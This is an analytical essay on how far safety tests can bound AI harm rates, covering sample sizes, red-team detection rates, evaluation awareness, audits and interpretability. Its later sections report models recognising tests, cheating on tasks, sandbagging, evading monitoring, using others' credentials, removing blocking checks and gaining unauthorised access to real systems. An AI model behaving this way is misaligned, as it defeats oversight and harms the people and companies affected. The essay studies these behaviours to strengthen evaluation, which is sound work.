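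A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. It would pass the largest suite in the audit, which has 2,100 items, 12% of the time. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass that larger suite 81% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. Suppose a developer has cut a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5% and wants to detect the improvement by testing. Kaur simulated this test 8,000 times for each suite size. At the usual significance level, a suite of AdvBench's size detected the improvement 23% of the time, and one of SafetyBench's size (2,100 items) detected it 59% of the time. To reach 80%, the developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is under 1% but too small to show that the model is safer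 than the previous one.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful answer. When 520 prompts are used to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. Both outcomes are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520. If the lower rate is still half the higher one, a single harmful answer counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375.

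For rare harms the order reverses, and a developer can learn much more from a failure than from a clean result. If the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer in 520 nearly doubles the odds that the risk is elevated, while a clean result barely changes them. Measured in bits (one bit doubles or halves the odds), the harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence.

Harm rates this low are plausible in practice. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-trained model might answer a given prompt unsafely. A tester who samples ten answers to that prompt will almost certainly see no unsafe ones. But a chatbot that handles 7 million requests a week at the same harm rate would give about seven unsafe answers in that week.

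### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

The formulas so far assume that the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often reword a limited number of templates. A model that refuses to write an email tricking someone out of a bank password will probably also refuse when the request says "message" instead of "email". The second refusal adds some evidence of safety, but less than a refusal of an unrelated request would.

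Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the full number of prompts if ρ is 0 but only the number of families if ρ is 1.

Even a weak correlation between related prompts makes a false pass more likely. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%. This is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends that evaluators also fit a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

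Her example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts held out from training and reported that on four of them it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. On one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

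### Fewer trials that separate better

A harm rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have succeeded, depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and what conditions they work under. Comparing rates from different set-ups can be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

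Testers can take advantage of this dependence by choosing a procedure that brings out a fault far more often than a fixed list of prompts would. Kaur extends her formula to any such procedure by replacing the two harm rates with *q₁*, the chance that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and *q₀*, the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean runs is then [(1 − *q₁*)/(1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ.

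Suppose a red team finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a campaign with no harm found, so one clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Two clean campaigns cut the odds by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729. By Kaur's calculation, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as one clean campaign that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

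A high attack success rate on unsafe models is not enough to achieve this. Suppose another team reports harm in 90% of unsafe models but also in 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it scores any mention of a dangerous subject as harmful. One clean campaign by this team cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five provide less evidence than one by the better team. If both rates were 90%, a clean result would provide no evidence.

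To measure *q₁*, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault they are looking for. A developer might train a copy of its model to slip security holes into certain programs, then ask a red team that has not been told about the fault to examine it. The share of campaigns that find the fault is an estimate of *q₁*. Airports test their screeners similarly, by sending through dummy weapons hidden in luggage. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch the fault.

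Even a few controls provide some information, because a rate like 90% is much easier to estimate than one like 1 in 100,000. But if a red team finds the fault in all of ten independent trials on control models, we can conclude only that its miss rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence. This bound comes from the same equation as before, applied to misses instead of harms.

A hundred messages from one expert count as a single trial if each is based on the model's last reply. A second trial would need a different person to start again without the first expert's notes. As noted earlier, the AI Security Institute's experts usually tried each scenario only once. A single attempt could still be good evidence if the institute knew how often such an attempt exposes the fault in a model that has it.

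Kaur's figures of 90% and 10% are illustrations, and she does not claim that any real red team has achieved them. The comparison with 4,400 prompts also needs care, because it would be hard to design a campaign that almost always finds harm in a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 but almost never in one with half that rate. Campaigns are better suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has a particular fault. The faults in the control models must also resemble those that might be in the real model, and the real model must behave in the test as the controls did. *q₀* is harder to measure than *q₁* because it requires models that are known to be acceptable. Positive controls therefore still require assumptions, but they replace an unknown detection rate with a measured one, which is a large improvement on reporting only that a red team found nothing.

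### Aircraft, cars and very rare failures

The same arithmetic applied to aircraft software in the early 1990s. The most often quoted requirement for critical systems in civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, though the figure formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this requirement is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

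If an observer starts with no particular belief about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours without failing is one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

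Such systems may still be reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers could build a system this reliable but would not know they had until it had been in use for a very long time.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the equation behind the rule of three to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. They calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show that driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an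 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

The same calculation gives much lower mileages for more frequent events. Driverless cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that their rate of reported injuries is no worse than that of human drivers. For reported crashes, they would need only 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the fleet could drive in about a month. This matches Kaur's result that testing is practical only for common failures.

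For this reason, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, in a reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* on a mailing list for safety engineers. He argued that seat belts and air bags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that autonomous cars will still have them. About a million miles of driving would then be enough.

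The suggestion saves hundreds of millions of miles of driving by assuming that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. That could be wrong, because driverless cars might avoid most minor bumps in car parks but still have high-speed collisions. They could then have far fewer crashes than human drivers without a matching fall in deaths. Checking the assumption would require the data on deaths in driverless cars that the method was meant to do without.

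AI developers have one advantage over the makers of cars and aircraft, because copies of a model are cheap to run. Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a developer with enough computing power could exceed it. Three million clean trials would put an upper bound of one in a million on the harm rate. But when statistical power stops being the main limit, other doubts become more important, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* after 20 years in which computing had become far cheaper. One such doubt is whether the program that checks the results is reliable.

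The program that checks a language model's answers is often another language model. If it wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000, people will have to read about 3,000 false alarms from 3 million trials. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to two in a million. If it always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the bound does not apply to answers of that kind. The developer would also need 3 million reasonably independent prompts, which rewording a few thousand templates would not provide.

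### What evidence about the design must rest on

Engineers usually know how they designed a system, what it is made of and how similar systems have performed. Nobody expects them to prove a new bridge safe through a huge number of test crossings, for example. Good evidence of this kind ought to reduce the number of trials needed.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a clean test should raise confidence in a system. They supposed that a system required to have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure had passed a thousand-hour test. They found that an observer could conclude that it met the requirement only if they had already given it nearly a 50% chance before the test. In one of their examples, the test raised the probability only from 46% to 50%, so almost all the confidence came from the evidence about the system's design.

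That evidence then has to justify nearly the whole claim, and Littlewood and Strigini examined its possible sources. One is the development method's track record. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the observer began with no view about how well it works, the probability that the next will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Even this is optimistic, because "success" here means meeting the extreme reliability requirement, and each of the ten earlier systems would need a long record in use to count as one. The new system must also be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

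Builders of physical structures often rely on safety margins. A beam that holds three times its intended load will very probably hold the intended load. This works because failure becomes more likely as a known stress increases. Software usually fails on particular combinations of inputs that aren't obvious, so testers may have no comparable stress to increase. Mathematical proof can help in some cases, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

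Another approach is to combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers. If the two fail independently, one in a million harmful requests results in a harmful answer that gets past the filter. A developer could support each figure with about 3,000 clean trials, so about 6,000 trials in total would seem to establish the one-in-a-million rate.

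Butler and Finelli examined this kind of argument in aircraft software, where separate teams would write versions of a program that would vote on each output. The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Similarly, a request disguised well enough to get past a model's training may also be more likely to produce an answer that gets past the filter.

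In the worst case, the filter misses every harmful answer that the model gives, and the combined rate is still 1 in 1,000. The developer would have to test the whole system about 3 million times to rule out a combined rate above one in a million without assuming independence. Butler and Finelli concluded more generally that experiments can show that safeguards fail together, but no feasible experiment can show that safeguards fail independently enough for extreme reliability.

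Some industries have responded by relying less on each part. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry advised against assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure could support that figure. Any further protection would have to come from separate safety mechanisms, which again raises the question of whether those mechanisms could fail together.

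In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit of this sort. They wrote that how much anyone can claim depends on the particular system and on what people know about similar ones, and that both can improve. They also distinguished evidence for a low failure rate from evidence that a system has no faults of a certain kind. Careful design and proof mainly provide the second, which can be valuable because a system without the fault will not fail from it however long it runs. But there was still little hard evidence about how well the recommended practices worked. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

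To rely on experience with earlier models, AI developers would need a record of how those models performed in tests and then behaved in use. Even the test results are often incomplete. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

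## Can a test show what a model would not do?

The calculations for clean results assume that each trial is a fair sample of what the system does. Developers often want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a harmful tendency, and the assumption is doubtful for both claims.

### Finding an ability and ruling one out

When a model breaks into a computer during a test, the testers know it can break into that computer. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped after too few attempts.

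*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes from this asymmetry that evaluations can establish lower but not upper bounds on a model's abilities. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance. A model may even learn a missing skill during a task from the material it is working with.

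Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and 100% when it had several. Repeating the original test a thousand times would only have made the 5% estimate more precise, without revealing that the model could do better.

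Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. To rule out misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a determined state. The exception doesn't cover a model that pursues its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit.

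A failed attempt cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. But, as with a red team that finds nothing, the failure is still useful evidence if evaluators know how often the same effort succeeds on models that have the ability. In 2024 evaluators rarely knew this, and the jump from 5% to 71% suggests that their early efforts missed a lot.

Developers relied on upper bounds anyway. In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation nonprofit METR said that companies implicitly treated low benchmark scores as evidence of safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the same article that such "inability arguments" would fail within a year.

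For some dangers, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm. OpenAI's safety framework has two main thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to its report on the models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer needs only a lower bound on a model's capability to conclude that it has crossed a threshold. But OpenAI also judged that Sol was below High for AI self-improvement, which requires an upper bound.

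### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026) had trouble establishing even a rough level of ability when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in June. METR's standard measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

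| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The third estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

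When a model cheats on a task, evaluators cannot tell from that attempt whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability, and counting it as a success could overestimate it. Discarding such attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. More attempts would not necessarily help, since the model might cheat on those too. METR also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats.

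Even so, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR thus reached a kind of upper bound, mainly by comparing Sol with other models. This is reasonable evidence about an ordinary new model. It would be much weaker for a model that departed sharply from the trend, and evaluators would most need a reliable upper bound in that case.

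The conclusion also depended partly on the developer's cooperation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a model recognises the test

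Tendencies are harder to test than abilities because evaluators need to know what a model does when nobody is evaluating it. A restaurant inspector has a similar problem if the staff recognise them. Ten more visits would give the inspector a better estimate of how clean the kitchen is on inspection days, but perhaps not of how clean it is on other days.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before answering and in the model's internal activity, since a model does not always write down everything that affects its behaviour.

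Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's researchers found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, though it had not written this in its reasoning. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlighted a figure of 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

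The 29% and the 43% measure different things, so they don't show a trend. For the later figure, an investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and another model then scored it from 1 to 10. A transcript counted towards the 43% only if the evidence linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Those choices could have made the model look either safer or less safe than it is.

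Other companies' models recognise tests too. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Neo Research, an outside group, reported similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). The true rates could be higher than the published ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

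Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, as may have happened in a 2025 study. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warns in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that better recognition of tests may have confounded these results, so some of the improvement might be limited to tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

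*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect more directly in a small experiment in November 2026. The experiment gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. When the line was included, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%.

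The author did the work in a couple of days, using one task and an unusually obvious cue, and calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice thought it exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If so, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on tasks designed as traps would be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found an effect in the opposite direction when they compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, in their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often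 in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

A likely reason is that many models misidentified the test's purpose. When they correctly identified it as testing whether they respected warnings, they respected the warnings 61.3% of the time. When they identified it as testing whether they resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material, they respected the warnings only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases matched real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

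These two experiments suggest that awareness does not always make models behave better, so evaluators can't treat test results as a best case. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A developer might therefore use such a test to compare two models even if it could not estimate either model's harm rate from the score.

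A model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills might also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can try to counter this by training the model further on the task to make it display the skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can provide examples of success, such as known software flaws, but not for skills that no human has.

### Making tests more realistic

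One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes software from the British AI Security Institute that imitates the environment where a model does real research work. None of the models tested could reliably tell the software's transcripts from real deployment data.

The institute, called UK AISI in the case study, then tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5) for sabotage of research and found none. But the models could to some extent recognise the scenarios designed to test safety, though they could not reliably recognise ordinary tasks run through the same software. The institute also noted that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success.

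Clues that a model is being tested are hard to remove completely. To test whether a model would sabotage research, evaluators have to give it an opportunity, and a convenient opportunity is a reason to suspect a test. If they use more ordinary tasks, they will rarely see the situation they want to study. Even if one generation of models finds an environment realistic, OpenAI writes, the next may easily identify it as artificial.

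### How often would an audit find the fault?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model consistently pursues some harmful aim. Evaluators audit the model and find nothing. How much this should reassure the developer depends on how often the audit would find such an aim in a model that had one.

This example assumes that 100 of 1,000 models like this one have the harmful aim and, for simplicity, that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 90% of the harmful models, it passes 10 of them along with the 900 sound ones. A model that passes has a 10/910, or 1.1%, chance of being harmful. If the audit detects only 30%, it passes 70 harmful models, and the chance is 70/970, or 7.2%. At a detection rate of 10%, a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.1%.

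Repeating a weak audit might help. If each audit independently has a 30% chance of detecting the aim, about three of the 100 harmful models will pass ten audits, and the chance that a model with ten clean results is harmful falls to 0.3%.

But suppose the detection rate is 30% because 30 of the harmful models do not try to hide their aim, while the other 70 recognise every audit and behave well during it. The first audit catches the 30 and the next nine catch no others, so the chance that a model with ten clean results is harmful is still 7.2%. The average detection rate of a single audit is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only that rate can't tell how much ten clean audits reduce the chance that a model is harmful.

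Deliberately planting faults, a form of positive control, is the most direct way to estimate how often testing detects them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (*Alignment Science Blog*, January 2026), Anthropic tested whether its auditing before release could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly.

The word "overt" matters because in another exercise the audit failed to detect a deliberately misaligned model that evaded oversight. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic responded that the behaviour had not appeared in its real internal use of models, and that its oversight systems would have caught it there. That may be true, but it is a claim about safeguards other than the audit. The exercises suggest that a single detection rate for an audit would be misleading, since the rate depends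 on the kind of fault and how well the model hides it.

Anthropic's audits have also missed a real fault. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose output repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence, the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

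Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area, but it has now added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real situations.

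Even a search of past records for a known kind of failure can miss cases. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include the fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but by the calculation used earlier for red teams, it only rules out a miss rate above about 53% with 95% confidence. The search may also be more likely to miss cases that look different from the known ones.

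METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

The first part of this argument is fairly weak, since catching models that misbehave openly is limited evidence about catching ones that don't. The second part is stronger, as the example of the 1,000 models shows. Suppose training makes harmful models better at hiding, so that the audit's detection rate falls from 90% to 30%. More models will then pass, but each clean result will be weaker evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring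 of its written reasoning in some tests.

Searches that adapt to the model should do better than fixed tests. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to vary tasks, observe the model's response and try again. It reports that these auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make these audits a central part of its safety arguments. The audits would be more persuasive if OpenAI published how often its auditors find deliberately planted faults.

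### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural testing can show that a model has an ability, and can measure its bias or robustness, but cannot show that the model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

Their reason is that a model hiding an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without one. Because a clean record is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio from the previous section is 1, and the record is no evidence of which model was tested. Better questions and larger samples don't change this as long as the model keeps hiding the objective.

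Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They use "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law's safety claims assume and the access that independent evaluators can usually get. For example, a regulator might want assurance about a model's hidden objectives when outside evaluators can only prompt it and read its answers.

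They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and examined seven closely. None of the seven consistently matched its claims to the access evaluators have. They thought better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, did worst because testing its claims about catastrophic risk would require kinds of access that evaluators do not yet use widely. Singapore's testing scheme did best because many of its claims can be broken into parts and tested separately.

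Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text, and deciding what access evaluators should be able to get is partly a question of values. Their main argument doesn't depend on the ratings.

How much a clean audit tells us depends on how well models can hide their objectives. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only for a model that hides its objective perfectly, and recent models have often left signs of misbehaviour in their actions and written reasoning. If audits expose a model's hidden objective 40% of the time, a clean audit is still useful evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. But evaluators would have to estimate the detection rate, and estimates from older models may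 become too optimistic as models get better at recognising tests.

### Looking inside the model

If a harmful model and a sound one can behave identically in tests, evaluators may be able to distinguish them by examining what happens inside. Seth and Sankarapu recommend three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a property, such as deception, from patterns in a model's internal activity.
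- Activation patching changes part of that activity to find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training can show whether the relevant pattern appeared during that training.

Some results are promising. In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a blind auditing exercise, teams that could inspect the model's internals did much better at uncovering a planted objective than a team without access to the data. This exercise is especially relevant because the auditors were looking for a hidden objective, not just individual deceptive answers.

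When deception is rare, even a 1% false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. It could still help people choose which answers to examine, but an alarm alone would not show that a model was deceptive.

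The bigger uncertainty is whether a probe detects the same thing in a new model. Engineers train probes on examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive, and a harmful aim that arose unexpectedly in the model's training may have a different internal pattern from those examples. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron can be involved in several unrelated things. Researchers can also mistake a pattern that accompanies deception for one that causes it. Sparse autoencoders, a leading method for separating these features, have done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic says its analyses of internal activity only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

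Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that inspecting a model's internals would just replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They respond by requiring all three kinds of evidence, and propose a trial in which an independent evaluator tries to reproduce a developer's results against thresholds set in advance, then publishes the outcome even if it fails. Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence than any one of them, though all three could miss the same problem. A developer might also train a model to pass the inspection without making it safer. The trial is feasible for models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but current secure hardware can't run the full procedure on the largest models.

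Evaluators also need companies to give them access. In June, METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release could not establish whether models were simply learning to evade monitoring, because this required deep access to a company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give such access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, evaluators can see training data, source code, monitoring systems and versions of a model from partway through training. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, and Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. This reduces the audit gap at OpenAI, at least for the evaluators it has chosen.

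In control evaluations, as Transformer explains, evaluators assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards, and they test whether it could succeed. They do not try to show that it has no harmful aims. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which expects some of its tellers to be dishonest and makes stealing difficult for all of them. Human red teams, often with AI assistance, devise strategies that a harmful model might use. A clean result is convincing only if the red teams are at least as good as the model at finding such strategies, so evaluators still need an upper bound on what the model can do.

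## Do test results hold when the model, its tools and its users change?

Evaluators test one version of a model with a particular set of tools and prompts. After release, the developer updates the model, businesses connect it to their own software, and users send requests that no tester thought of. Evaluators therefore need to know how much of a result still holds after a change, since they usually can't count on the system staying the same the way engineers testing an exhaust manifold can count on the foundry to keep making the same part.

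### The share of use that nobody tested

Suppose that a share *e* of real use is unlike anything in the test, while the rest resembles it. For the rest, the test gives an upper bound *u* on the harm rate. The evaluators know nothing about the untested share, and in the worst case all of it ends in harm. The harm rate in use could then be as high as

(1 − *e*)*u* + *e*

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a *u* of 0.57%. If the share of real use unlike those prompts, *e*, is 5%, the bound is 0.95 × 0.57% + 5%, or about 5.5%. Ten times as many clean trials of the same kind would lower it only to about 5.05%, and no number of them could bring it below 5%. Testers would do better to look for the missing kinds of use. If they reduced *e* to 1% and *u* stayed the same, the bound would fall to about 1.6%.

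This is pessimistic, since nobody expects every untested request to end in harm. If at most 10% of them did, the overall bound would be about 1%. But the test can't establish that 10% limit. That takes a separate argument that the new uses resemble the tested ones in whatever makes the model behave well. Kaur calls this missing step a linking assumption, and shows that without one a clean test result puts no limit on the harm rate in use. The harmful requests might be ones that users send very often but the test almost never includes.

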